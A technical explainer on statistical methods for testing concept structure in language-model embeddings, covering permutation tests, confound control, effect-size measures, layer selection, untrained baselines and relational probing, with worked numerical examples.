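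The pairs aren't independent, although the calculation assumes they are. Each city appears in 3,526 pairs, so one unusual vector affects 3,526 cosines. The cosines also constrain each other. If Lyon has a cosine of 0.9 with both Marseille and Nice, the cosine between Marseille and Nice must be at least 0.62.

Durstewitz and Buehler measured this dependence in their study of people's definitions. They modelled the dissimilarity of two people's definitions as an overall mean, plus an effect for each person, plus a remainder. The effects of individual people accounted for 65% to 73% of the variation, depending on the concept. If the share is 70%, the usual formula makes the standard error of the average cosine about nine times too small for 125 people, and would make it about 50 times too small for 3,527 cities. Some of this error cancels out in a similarity gap because each city counts towards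 both averages, but some remains when countries have different numbers of cities.

### The permutation test

A permutation test leaves all the cosines as they are and moves only the category labels:

1. Compute the similarity gap with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the concepts, so that each category keeps its size but gets random members.
3. Recompute the gap from the same cosines.
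4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 9,999.
5. Count the shuffles whose gap is at least as large as the real one.

If r of R shuffles match or beat the real gap, the p-value is:

p = (r + 1) / (R + 1)

The p-value estimates how often a gap this large would appear if the labels were unrelated to the vectors. The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that without it, p could be 0, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

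The tester has to shuffle the country labels among the concepts, not the pairs. Shuffling "same country" and "different country" among pairs could label Lyon and Marseille "same country", Marseille and Nice "same country", but Lyon and Nice "different country". No assignment of each city to one country could produce those labels, and the test would again treat the pairs as independent.

Ecologists use the same procedure, which they call ANOSIM, to test whether sites differ in their mix of species. PRIMER-E's *Testing for differences between groups of samples* explains it step by step. The closely related Mantel test correlates two tables of pairwise values. *Multivariate analyses in microbial ecology* describes a version in which one table holds a 1 for pairs from the same habitat and a 0 for all others. When category sizes are fixed, a larger gap always gives a larger correlation, so both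 tests give the same p-value.

Here is an invented example with three fruits and three computer parts:

| | plum | apple | keyboard | monitor | printer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| plum | | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| apple | | | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| keyboard | | | | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| monitor | | | | | 0.64 |

The average similarity is 0.65 for the six within-category pairs and 0.51 for the nine across-category pairs, a gap of 0.14. *Apple* is fairly close to the computer parts, as one might expect, since it is also a company's name.

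There are only ten ways to split six concepts into two groups of three, so the tester can try them all. The best wrong split puts *apple* with *keyboard* and *monitor*, and has a gap of 0.02. The worst has a gap of −0.04. The average over all ten is exactly zero, because every pair falls within a group in four of the ten splits. (Other measures can have a chance level well above zero. It was about 0.31 for the measure of analogies in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026).)

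The real gap is six times the next largest, but p is still 1/10, because one of the ten arrangements does this well. Six concepts in two equal groups can never give a lower p, however clear the difference is. PRIMER-E gives the number of distinct arrangements for k categories of n members each:

arrangements = (kn)! / ((n!)^k × k!)

| Categories | Arrangements | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
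| Two of three | 10 | 0.1 |
| Two of four | 35 | 0.03 |
| Two of five | 126 | 0.008 |
| Three of four | 5,775 | 0.0002 |

The last row matches the earlier list of 12 diseases, so that list is long enough to give a low p-value, even though it is too short to estimate the gap precisely. The number of shuffles also limits how low p can go, so 20 random shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048.

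### Keeping confounds in the shuffles

A low p-value shows that the labels are related to the vectors, but the connection could be spelling, language or word frequency. In *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) sorted 134 country names by how often they occur in BERT's training text. The average cosine between countries was 0.610 in the rarest tenth and 0.582 in the most common tenth. Haiti had a cosine of at least 0.7 with 59 other countries, while France did with only 21. Frequency explained only 8% of the variation in countries' average similarity to the others, but an effect of this size could easily produce a gap of 0.03 or less.

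The remedy is to shuffle labels only among concepts that match on the confound. Suppose two invented countries have ten cities each. One has eight cities with French names and two with German names, and the other has two with French names and eight with German names. The model's vectors reflect only language, with a cosine of 0.7 for two names in the same language and 0.5 otherwise. The mean cosine is then 0.629 within countries and 0.564 across them, a gap of 0.065.

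If the tester shuffles the country labels freely among all the names, only 2.3% of arrangements have a gap this large, so the countries appear to matter. If the tester instead shuffles the labels separately within the French names and within the German names, each country always keeps eight names in one language and two in the other. Every arrangement then has a gap of 0.065, so p is 1. The confound has the same effect in these shuffles as in the real data, so it cannot produce a low p-value.

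*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of control when probing unembeddings for word categories such as animals. It shuffled the labels within bins of words with similar frequency, length and other properties. In vegan, a software package for ecologists, the "strata" option does this.

Restricted shuffling leaves fewer arrangements. In one of PRIMER-E's examples, biologists compared sand that crabs had disturbed with undisturbed sand, taking two samples of each kind from each of four patches. Shuffling only within patches leaves 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 arrangements, so p can't go below about 0.012. If every country has its own language, no label can move, and the test can't separate the effect of country from that of language.

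For cities, location is also a confound. A country's cities lie close together, so vectors that reflect only rough position will still produce a country gap. Free shuffling removes this closeness by scattering each country's label across the whole world. *Inferential Structure Determination of Chromosomes from Single-Cell Hi-C Data* cites the criticism that free shuffling in the Mantel test makes p too small when neighbouring items are alike. Shuffling within continents, or within smaller regions that several countries share, reduces the problem.

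### Measuring the size of the difference

With thousands of concepts, even a tiny gap can be significant. GPT-2's gap of 0.01 might well pass a permutation test on 3,527 cities, and it would still be tiny. The tester therefore needs a measure of size as well, and there are four common ones:

| Measure | What it gives | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity gap | Difference between the two mean cosines | 0 |
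| AUC | Probability that a random within-category pair has a higher cosine than a random across-category pair | 0.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Share of concepts whose most similar concept is in the same category | (category size − 1) / (number of concepts − 1) |
| Cluster agreement | Match between the categories and groups that a program finds without the labels | 0, if the measure corrects for chance |

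AUC stands for "area under the curve", after a graph that statisticians use to compute it. In the example with fruits and computer parts, the lowest within-category cosine is 0.60 and the highest across-category cosine is 0.58, so the AUC is 1. ANOSIM's measure, R, is calculated by ranking all the pairs by similarity and comparing the average rank of within-category pairs with that of across-category pairs. R equals 2 × AUC − 1, so it contains the same information.

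AUC depends only on the order of the cosines. A component that all the vectors share equally leaves it unchanged, which makes it a useful companion to the rescaled gap. It also shows how much the two sets of cosines overlap, which the gap can't do. If both sets follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, a gap of 0.06 can mean very different things:

| Standard deviation of the cosines | AUC |
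|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.92 |
| 0.06 | 0.76 |
| 0.12 | 0.64 |

A histogram of each set shows how much the sets overlap. Liétard and colleagues plotted histograms for Word2Vec, RoBERTa and the two BERT models but gave no number for the overlap. They showed no histograms for GPT-2 and RoBERTa-large, which had the smallest gaps.

Nearest-neighbour accuracy is much stricter than AUC when there are many categories. Suppose a city has 20 others in its country and 3,506 abroad, and its cosine with each of the 20 is higher than with 99% of the foreign cities. Its AUC is 0.99, but the other 35 foreign cities are closer to it than any city in its own country, so its nearest neighbour is in another country.

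The reverse happens when a category consists of close couples. Suppose six fruits form three couples, such as lemon and lime, with a cosine of 0.9 within each couple and 0.5 for every other pair, including each pair of a fruit and a computer part. Each fruit's nearest neighbour is then another fruit, but the fruits' mean cosine with each other is only 0.08 higher than their mean cosine with the computer parts. Each fruit is close to its partner but no closer to the other fruits than to the computer parts.

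Using more neighbours makes the measure less dependent on such pairs. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, 2026) took the ten nearest neighbours of each of 384 nouns from six categories and computed the share from the same category. The models process images, so each noun was presented as a picture of the written word. The best model trained on images alone scored 0.308, compared with about 0.164 expected by chance if the categories were equal in size.

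Shani and colleagues measured cluster agreement by having a program sort words into as many groups as there were human categories, then scoring how well the groups matched the categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' input vectors averaged about 0.45 and their best layers about 0.55. Some of that rise may come from picking each model's best layer. Cluster agreement can be low even when the gap is clearly positive, for example if the program groups cities by language and the labels are countries.

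A single strong category can raise the overall score on any of these measures. Suppose there are three categories of ten concepts. Pairs within the first category have a cosine of 0.8, and all other pairs have a cosine of 0.5. The gap is 0.1, the AUC is 0.67, and nearest-neighbour accuracy is about 54%, compared with 31% by chance. All three results look moderately good, but the cosines don't distinguish the second and third categories at all. To detect this, the tester can compute a gap for each category, which is the mean cosine among its members minus the mean cosine between members and outsiders. In this example, the gaps are 0.3, 0 and 0.

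Separate gaps can also reveal when a difference in spread is affecting the overall gap. According to vegan's documentation, ANOSIM can confound differences between groups with differences in their spread, and the similarity gap can do the same. Suppose two equally large categories are centred on the same direction, but one is tight, with a mean cosine of 0.81, and the other is loose, with 0.25. If the words' deviations from that direction are at right angles to one another, each cosine across the categories is √0.81 × √0.25 = 0.45. The within-category mean is 0.53, so the gap is 0.08 even though the categories share a centre. The separate gaps are 0.36 for the tight category and −0.20 for the loose one, and the negative value is the warning sign.

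### Choosing the layer on separate concepts

Testing every layer of a 32-layer model gives 32 chances to find a significant gap. If the layers were independent and the labels meaningless, the chance of p falling below 0.05 in at least one layer would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. With 80 layers, it would be 98%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figures are lower, but deeper models are still more likely to show a significant gap by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found this problem in studies that compare the vectors of different models and report the best-matching layers.

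They solve this by including the choice of layer in the permutation test. For each shuffle, the tester computes the gap at every layer with the same shuffled labels and keeps the largest. The p-value is the share of these maxima that are at least as large as the largest real gap, again with 1 added to both counts. The AUC or the rescaled gap works better here than the raw gap, which shrinks in layers with high anisotropy.

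This corrects the p-value but not the size of the largest gap. Correcting the size still requires choosing the layer on one set of concepts and measuring the gap on another. Splitting the concepts by category is a stronger check than splitting the members of each category, because it shows whether the layer also works for new categories. For example, one could use fruits and tools to choose the layer, then animals and vehicles to measure the gap.

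A short list has too few items to split. If the tester set aside half of the 12 diseases, the remaining two per chapter would allow only 15 arrangements, and p could not fall below 0.067. The tester can keep all 12 by fixing the layer in advance or by using the largest gap in each shuffle.

### An untrained copy as a control

Even a model that has learned nothing can produce a gap. For example, names that share a token, such as *San Diego* and *San Antonio*, can have similar vectors when the tester averages over tokens. To check for this, the tester repeats the whole analysis, with the same concepts, templates and layer, on an untrained copy of the model, and preferably on several. Each copy has the same layers and tokenizer, but a different set of random numbers in place of the learned weights.

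In Gjølbye and colleagues' study, an untrained model scored 0.183 for the nouns, more than half of the best model's 0.308. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compared models' vectors with brain data, found that random weights also gave scores above zero, so a positive score for a model trained on computer code didn't show that the training had helped.

Training can even lower a similarity score. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured how similarly 14 models arrange their vectors for 800 problems. The average similarity was 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. These scores compare models rather than concepts, but they show how much similarity can come from a network's design.

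If the untrained copy has nearly the same AUC as the trained model, the trained model's gap is poor evidence of learning. A copy at chance level is reassuring, but spelling could still explain the gap, because the trained model may have learned to respond to spelling more strongly than random weights do.

### Comparing two models

If one model's gap has a p-value of 0.03 and another's has 0.08, the first model's gap isn't necessarily larger. Shuffling the labels can't test whether it is. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, shuffling simulates the case where neither model's vectors are related to the labels, while the question is whether both are related to them equally strongly.

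The standard method for this is the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment with new concepts:

1. Take the concepts that both models cover, and compute the rescaled gap or AUC for each model on the same pairs.
2. Draw concepts at random from each category, putting each one back after drawing it, until the category has its original size.
3. Form all pairs of the drawn concepts, leaving out any pair of a concept with its own copy.
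4. Recompute the measure for both models on this sample and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

If the interval excludes zero, the models probably differ. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, also draw whole items rather than pairs, because the pairs are not independent. They leave out pairs made of two copies of the same item. A concept has a cosine of 1 with itself, and in a category of ten, about a tenth of the drawn pairs are copies, so keeping them would raise a within-category mean of 0.60 to about 0.64.

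Using the same concepts for both models makes the comparison more precise, because a list that happens to be easy for one is often easy for the other. If each gap has a standard error of 0.03 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.019, compared with 0.042 for separate lists.

Nili and colleagues note that the basic bootstrap is slightly optimistic, so a difference whose interval only just excludes zero should be interpreted with caution. The interval also reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of concepts within these categories. A claim about countries in general requires drawing countries at random too. Repeated concepts are a problem for nearest-neighbour accuracy because they change which concepts are neighbours. Gjølbye and colleagues instead drew random subsets of 80% of the words without repeats, then adjusted the standard error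 for the smaller sample size.

The same method works for comparing one model before and after further training. Suppose the within-category and across-category means are 0.60 and 0.50 before training, and 0.80 and 0.75 afterwards. The raw gap halves from 0.10 to 0.05, but the rescaled gap is 0.20 both times. The training may only have added a component that all the vectors share.

When there are many categories, a sign-flip test is a simple alternative. The tester first computes the change in each category's rescaled gap. If training had no effect, increases and decreases would be equally likely, so the tester randomly reverses the signs of these changes many times and counts how often the average is at least as large as the real one. Five categories allow only 32 sign patterns, so p can't fall below 0.031, while ten allow 1,024. The test is approximate here because the categories' gaps share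 across-category pairs.

Liétard and colleagues suggested training a model further on atlases to see whether its vectors would match real geography better. Such a test should also measure a domain that atlases hardly mention, such as fruits and computer parts. If the gap grows by 0.05 both for countries and for fruits and computer parts, the extra training has probably changed the vectors in general, and the larger gap for countries may not be due to the geography in the atlases.

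## What the gap says about particular relations

A significant gap shows that a model's vectors group the concepts partly as the labels do, but it shows much less about how any two concepts are related. For example, Rome is the capital of Italy, a capital like Paris, an Italian city like Milan and, in legend, the city that Romulus founded. The cosine for each of these pairs is a single number that doesn't identify the relation.

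The cosine of *Rome* and *Italy* is also the same in either order, since a · b equals b · a. It therefore can't be used to distinguish "Rome is the capital of Italy" from "Italy is the capital of Rome". Ranking countries by their cosine with *Rome* might put Italy first, but the ranking would be the same whichever relation the tester had in mind.

### How several relations end up in one cosine

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose a simple account of how one vector can hold many facts. A subject's vector is the sum of one vector per attribute, and a later part of the network picks out the attribute that the prompt asks for. Suppose a city has only two attributes, its country and whether it is a capital, and the attribute vectors have length 1 and are at right angles:

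Rome = Italy + capital

Milan = Italy + not a capital

Paris = France + capital

The dot product of two cities' vectors is then the number of attributes they share. Each vector has length √2, so the cosine is half that number. Rome has a cosine of 0.5 with Milan because they share a country, and the same cosine with Paris because both are capitals.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store facts this way. They also trained small models on random facts about 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. When the vectors had too few dimensions to hold all the facts, 78% to 84% of the errors gave an attribute of the right subject for the wrong relation, as if a model asked for someone's birthplace had given their occupation.

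Mixing relations also forces the embeddings of some unrelated things closer together. *Distilling Semantic Concept Embeddings from Contrastively Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Li, Kteich and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a submarine, which is like a shark because it goes under water and like a truck because it can run on diesel. If *submarine* has a cosine of 0.8 with both, *shark* and *truck* must have a cosine of at least 0.28 with each other, although they share neither property.

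The labels in a similarity test determine which relation it examines. If cities are labelled by country, the gap shows whether cities in the same country are more similar, on average, than cities in different countries. It doesn't show whether the model connects each city with the right country. If the tester relabelled every Italian city "Japan" and every Japanese city "Italy", the gap would be the same.

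### Similarity and relatedness

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested whether a model's vectors reflect similarity, as between *car* and *lorry*, or mere relatedness, as between *car* and *petrol*. They used two sets of word pairs that people had rated, SimLex-999 for similarity only and MTurk-771 mainly for relatedness.

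They took the vectors from LLaMA3-70B with a reverse dictionary. The prompt lists definitions, each followed by an arrow and the word it defines, and ends with a new definition and an arrow. The vector is the hidden state at that last arrow, in the second-to-last layer. These were the correlations with people's ratings:

| Vectors | Measure of similarity | SimLex-999 | MTurk-771 |
|---|---|---|---|
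| LLaMA3-70B, 48 examples in the prompt | Cosine | 0.705 | 0.668 |
| LLaMA3-70B, 48 examples in the prompt | Rank correlation | 0.771 | 0.755 |
| FastText, a static embedding | Better of the two | 0.464 | 0.753 |

The older vectors capture relatedness well but similarity poorly. BERT scored highest of them on SimLex-999, at only 0.581. So with static embeddings, a gap may reflect which words go together more than which words name the same kind of thing.

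Xu and colleagues conclude that cosine in the large model captures genuine similarity instead of relatedness. Their numbers don't support a claim that strong, because 0.705 and 0.668 are close and come from different word pairs. A safer conclusion is that the large model's vectors reflect both.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to vectors taken from a concept's name. A definition often states what kind of thing the word refers to, so the prompt itself may supply the category. The model is also about to produce the defined word at the arrow, much like the one-word summary in PromptEOL.

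The vectors capture some kinds of similarity better than others. Xu and colleagues used them to predict which of three objects people had picked as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52% of the time. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and because people disagree with each other, no method could be right more than about 68% of the time. Errors were most frequent when people had chosen by colour, followed by texture and shape. A list that grouped lemons with canaries because both are yellow would therefore probably show a smaller gap than one that grouped lemons with limes.

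### Typical and untypical members

A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The similarity gap can't detect this difference, since swapping the vectors of *robin* and *penguin* would leave both averages unchanged.

Shani and colleagues tested for it separately, using data from 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated how good an example of its category each item was. They combined the data into a list of 1,049 items in 34 categories and used it to test more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

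The models did fairly well on categories alone, and size mattered surprisingly little. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, had a cluster agreement of 0.60, compared with an average of about 0.55 for the models' best layers. It matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe came close to the best layers of recent models.

To test typicality, Shani and colleagues computed the cosine between each item and its category name, such as *robin* and *bird*, and correlated these cosines with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, but about 0.25 to 0.40 for Word2Vec, GloVe and most of the models that, like BERT, read the words on both sides. The layers that best separated categories matched people's ratings less well than the input vectors did, so a tester who picks a layer for its large gap may get one with little detail inside each category.

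Shani and colleagues see this as a basic difference between how models and people organise concepts, but part of it may come from the measure. *Robin* is a member of the category *bird*, which is a different relation from that between two members, and *bird* is a far more frequent word than most names of birds. Comparing each item with the average vector of the category's other members would avoid using the category's name. Xu and colleagues assigned 962 objects to 23 categories this way and got 91% right, but they didn't use the distances to predict typicality.

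A finer description of the vectors hasn't helped so far. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the study with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of thousands, many of which have a recognisable meaning. In place of the cosine they used the overlap between two words' active features:

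overlap = features active for both words / features active for at least one

If *robin* and *bird* have four active features each and share two, the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. In the main experiment, with a small Gemma model, the correlations between overlap and human typicality were around zero, so more typical members did not reliably share more features with their category. The features also recovered the categories no better than the cosine did, and the overlap mostly followed the model's own cosines. Because the overlap is symmetric, it can't show the direction of a relation.

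Bolik and colleagues then added adjectives to nouns, and the active features changed far more than people's idea of the object would. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so *shovel* should have kept its features and perhaps gained some for *yellow*. The change makes it risky to read a feature list as a list of the object's properties.

### Vector offsets

To test a relation itself, the simplest method is to subtract one vector from the other. The offset from *Rome* to *Italy* is the vector of *Italy* minus the vector of *Rome*. Unlike the cosine it has a direction, because the offset from *Italy* to *Rome* is its exact opposite. If the model represents "capital of" as an offset, the same step should lead from *Paris* to *France*:

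Italy − Rome + Paris ≈ France

Suppose *Rome* is (3, 0, 0), *Italy* is (3, 0, 1), *Paris* is (0, 3, 0) and *France* is (0, 3, 1). The offset from *Rome* to *Italy* is (0, 0, 1), and adding it to *Paris* gives exactly *France*.

Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023) tested such analogies in *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*. One example is that Hefei is to Anhui as Guiyang is to Guizhou, where each pair is a Chinese city and its province. The researchers checked whether the fourth word was among the nearest neighbours of the computed point, and larger models generally did better.

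However, the formula they print subtracts in the wrong direction for this example. In the invented case above, the same mistake gives *Rome* − *Italy* + *Paris* = (0, 3, −1), which has a cosine of 0.8 with *France*, 0 with *Rome* and −0.1 with *Italy*. *France* is still the closest word apart from *Paris*. The mistake may or may not also be in their code, but the example shows that an analogy test can succeed without using the relation, just because *Paris* and *France* are close. The obvious control is to leave out the offset and look at the neighbours of *Paris* alone.

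A stricter test avoids neighbours altogether:

1. List pairs that stand in the relation, such as Rome and Italy, Paris and France, Tokyo and Japan.
2. Compute the offset for each pair.
3. Average the cosines between the offsets.
4. Pair the capitals with the wrong countries at random, and repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

The random pairings are necessary because any offset from a city to a country includes the general difference between cities and countries. Only what the offsets of the correct pairs share beyond that difference is evidence for the "capital of" relation.

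Some relations can't be a constant offset. France borders Spain and Spain borders France, so adding the offset for "borders" twice must lead back to the start, which is possible only if the offset is zero. "Is a city in" can't be a constant offset either, because if the same offset led from both *Rome* and *Milan* to *Italy*, *Rome* and *Milan* would have the same vector.

Offsets work better for scales. Xu and colleagues subtracted the vector of *ant* from that of *whale* to get a direction for size, then compared other animals' vectors with it. Across 52 pairs of a category and a feature, such as animals and speed, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82. But the prompt in this test gave the two extremes and asked for each item's rating, so the vectors partly encode the rating the model was about to give.

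### Linear relational embeddings

A more flexible method multiplies the subject's vector by a table of numbers, or matrix, before adding a constant. Hernandez and colleagues used this form, called a linear relational embedding, for their work on musicians and instruments:

object ≈ β × W × subject + b

Each relation has its own W and b, and β is a single number. The matrix W solves the problem with *Rome* and *Milan* because it can discard the difference between them. If *Rome* is (3, 1) and *Milan* is (3, −1), a W that keeps the first number and sets the second to zero turns both into (3, 0). Going from the object back to the subject requires a different formula.

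W doesn't come from training a probe. Hernandez and colleagues derived it from the model itself:

1. Write a prompt that calls for the relation, such as "Miles Davis plays the", with seven solved examples before it.
2. Take the subject's hidden state at its last token in a middle layer, and the final hidden state from which the model predicts the next word.
3. Work out how much each number in the final state would change if each number in the subject's state changed slightly. These rates of change form W.
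4. Subtract W × subject from the final state to get b.
5. Repeat this for eight subjects, and average the Ws and the bs.
6. Apply the formula to new subjects, and count how often it leads to the same next word as the full model.

The share in step 6 is called faithfulness. The factor β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for W's underestimate of how strongly the output changes. A plain offset without the matrix was less faithful for every type of relation.

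Whether the formula works also depends on the layer. For the sport an athlete plays, it worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. The failure disappeared when the prompt left out "plays the sport of", so that the answer came directly after the name. The late layers probably drop facts about the athlete once the model has to predict *plays*, which is another reason not to use embeddings from the last layers in a similarity test.

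The method can also find a relation that the model's answer contradicts. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, then had it complete the same sentence. The model almost always repeated the falsehood. They also applied the formula for capitals to the hidden state of the last *England* in the prompt, and used similar formulas for other relations. The formulas ranked the true answer first in 54% of such cases.

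In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness was 87.5% for a country's capital but 7.5% for a person's father. To find out why, they built a similar read-out without using the relation, from the neutral prompt "X is known for" and other subjects of the same type. They then measured how highly this read-out ranked the answer the model gives when asked about the relation. Over 28 relations, this score correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69.

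The natural explanation is that a relation is easy to read out when the subject's name evokes the answer, as *France* evokes *Paris*. Such facts may also contribute more to the cosine similarity. If so, a gap would reflect a concept's well-known properties more than its less prominent ones.

High faithfulness can also be misleading. The formula for people's universities scores well partly because scoring uses only the first token, and the model's first token was *University* for 54 of 91 people. Shared names can also distort results. The name of the actor Rolf Thommessen produced a token from *whistleblower*, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen works on whistleblowing. A tester who puts obscure people on a concept list may be comparing the vectors of more famous namesakes.

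Rohweder and colleagues also swapped parts between the capital and largest-city formulas, using 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The capital formula's constant b produced 12 capitals with either formula's subject part, but none on its own. The largest-city constant produced 12 largest cities with its own subject part and 8 with the capital formula's. The counts are small, but they are consistent with a country's vector holding several facts and a separate component selecting one.

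Results from larger training sets support the same conclusion. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to map a subject's hidden state to the unembedding of the answer, using facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata that the model already knew. In three models, the probe at the best layer gave the right first token 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. As with any trained probe, this doesn't show whether the model itself retrieves the fact this way.

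### Comparing whole patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis compares two sets of vectors that represent the same items. The tester computes the similarity of every pair of items within each set, then correlates the two lists of similarities, leaving out each item's similarity with itself. The two sets don't have to share any directions or even have the same number of dimensions. The psychologists Shepard and Chipman described the idea in 1970. In their example, the mental representation of a square doesn't have to be square, only more like the representation of a rectangle than that of a green flash.

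The second table can hold facts about the world, such as the distances between countries. Models A and B from the discussion of the original experiment have the same gap, although A places France closest to Spain and B places it closest to Japan. The true order from closest to farthest is France–Spain, France–Japan, Spain–Japan. Model A's cosines have a rank correlation of 0.87 with this order and model B's have 0, so this comparison distinguishes the two models when the gap does not.

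Xu and colleagues used the method to compare models. Models whose similarity tables were more like LLaMA3-70B's scored better on tests of language understanding and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. Larger models with more training data tended to have both more similar tables and higher scores, so the correlation doesn't show that a better arrangement of concepts improves a model's answers.

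**Water and temperature.** Cowley and colleagues turned the method into a test of analogies in November 2026. They asked whether a small Gemma model arranges words for water, from *ice* to *steam*, as it arranges temperatures in degrees. The procedure was this:

1. For each concept, average the hidden states over texts that express it, subtract the average over texts that don't, and scale the result to length 1.
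2. Subtract the vector of a colder item from that of a warmer one. The researchers call the result a move. The move from *icy water* to *boiling water* corresponds to the move from 1 to 100 °C.
3. Compute the cosine distance between every two moves among the water words, and do the same among the temperatures.
4. Correlate the two tables by rank.
5. Shuffle which water word goes with which temperature, rebuild the moves, and repeat step 4 many times.

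The 18 water words lay on three scales, such as kinds of precipitation, and gave 49 moves and so 1,176 pairs of moves. In layer 10, the correlation between the tables was 0.62. The shuffled pairings averaged 0.31, and only 5% of them exceeded 0.41.

The chance level is far above zero because moves share endpoints. Even if all the concept vectors were at right angles, with no structure to find, two moves that start from the same word would have a cosine of 0.5. Two moves in a chain, such as *ice* to *slush* and *slush* to *steam*, would have −0.5, and two moves without a common word would have 0. This pattern appears in both tables however the tester pairs the words.

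Corresponding moves in the two domains pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a mean cosine of only 0.07, so a test for one shared "warmer" direction would have found almost nothing. Even within each domain the moves had little direction in common, with a mean cosine of 0.16 for moves among water words and 0.24 for moves among temperatures. The domains agree in how the moves are arranged relative to each other. This link didn't come from the prompts, because the texts about water contained no temperatures in degrees and the texts about temperatures contained no water words.

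The finding has some weak points. At layer 10, adding a temperature's vector to the model's hidden states often failed to make the model talk about that temperature, so many of these vectors may be poor representations. The method also can't always distinguish a scale from its reverse. If the temperatures lay evenly along a symmetrical curve, pairing *boiling water* with the coldest temperature and *icy water* with the hottest would give the same score as the correct pairing. Two unrelated scales might also agree simply because both are ordered. Comparing water words with years, for example, could test this.

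Cowley and colleagues found similar agreement for three common metaphors: argument as war, ideas as food and importance as size. Their texts used words such as *attack* and *digest* only literally. Comparing the concept vectors without taking moves revealed only one of the three. The result for ideas as food is fragile, because at layer 10 it was no longer significant after the researchers removed one pair whose vector didn't work.

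Only 2 of 10 pairs of professions passed the test, in which, for example, doctor, patient and clinic should match lawyer, client and law firm. The researchers suspect that the professions are too similar for the moves to cancel out everything else they share. The results for water and the metaphors were replicated in two models with 32 billion parameters. Cowley and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that a model uses the arrangement when it answers a question.

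### Matching a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph such as Wikidata stores named relations, for example that Rome is the capital of Italy. Programs can turn the graph into vectors, usually placing linked items close together. Christiansen and colleagues compared these vectors with those of language models. They used 16,000 English words to fit a rotation and rescaling from one space to the other, then applied it to 4,000 new words.

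For the best model, OpenAI's text-embedding service ada-002, more than 60% of the new words landed where their own graph vector was among the 50 nearest, compared with 1.25% expected by chance. Within most model families, the match improved with model size. The paper calls this strong evidence that language models organise concepts as people do.

A match between the two spaces on new words is good evidence that their overall layouts are similar, because the fitted rotation can't have memorised those words. But nearness in the graph's vectors can come from any link. Rome may be near Italy as its capital and near Romulus as its founder, so a match, like a single cosine, doesn't show which relation is responsible. To test one relation, the tester can build the second table from that relation alone, such as a 1 for each pair of countries that share a border and a 0 for every other pair, and correlate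 it with the model's cosines. The tester can then shuffle the countries within each continent to check whether the vectors reflect borders or only the continent.

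## Whether word co-occurrence alone explains the result

If cities in the same country have more similar vectors than cities in different countries, the model may have learned something about where cities are, or only which words appear together. *Lyon* and *Marseille* both occur near *French*, *euro* and *Paris*, and that alone could make their vectors similar. Gurnee and Tegmark describe the choice as between "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" and a more coherent representation of the real world. Most of the evidence comes from geography, where researchers can compare the vectors with a map.

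### The case for each side

The argument for a world model starts from compression. Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 places form 783 million pairs, but two coordinates per place, or 79,170 numbers, are enough to calculate every distance. A model that has to predict text about these places would benefit from learning something like their positions. A reader argued in the comments on *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) that a model that has learned these positions could also infer the distance between two towns that no text mentions together.

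The argument for co-occurrence is that places in one region share a language, a currency, institutions and weather, so their names appear near similar words. A probe trained on the true coordinates of thousands of places can then learn that vectors typical of French towns belong at about 46 degrees north. In that case, the vectors contain only regional associations, and the probe learns where the regions are from its training coordinates. If static embeddings give much the same result, there is no need to assume that the language model's vectors contain more than these associations.

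The two sides can agree that Word2Vec's vectors yield a map and still disagree about what that shows, which another commenter, gwern, called "a modus ponens/tollens thing". One person concludes that Word2Vec has a small world model, and another that a map is no evidence of a world model.

### Maps from word counts

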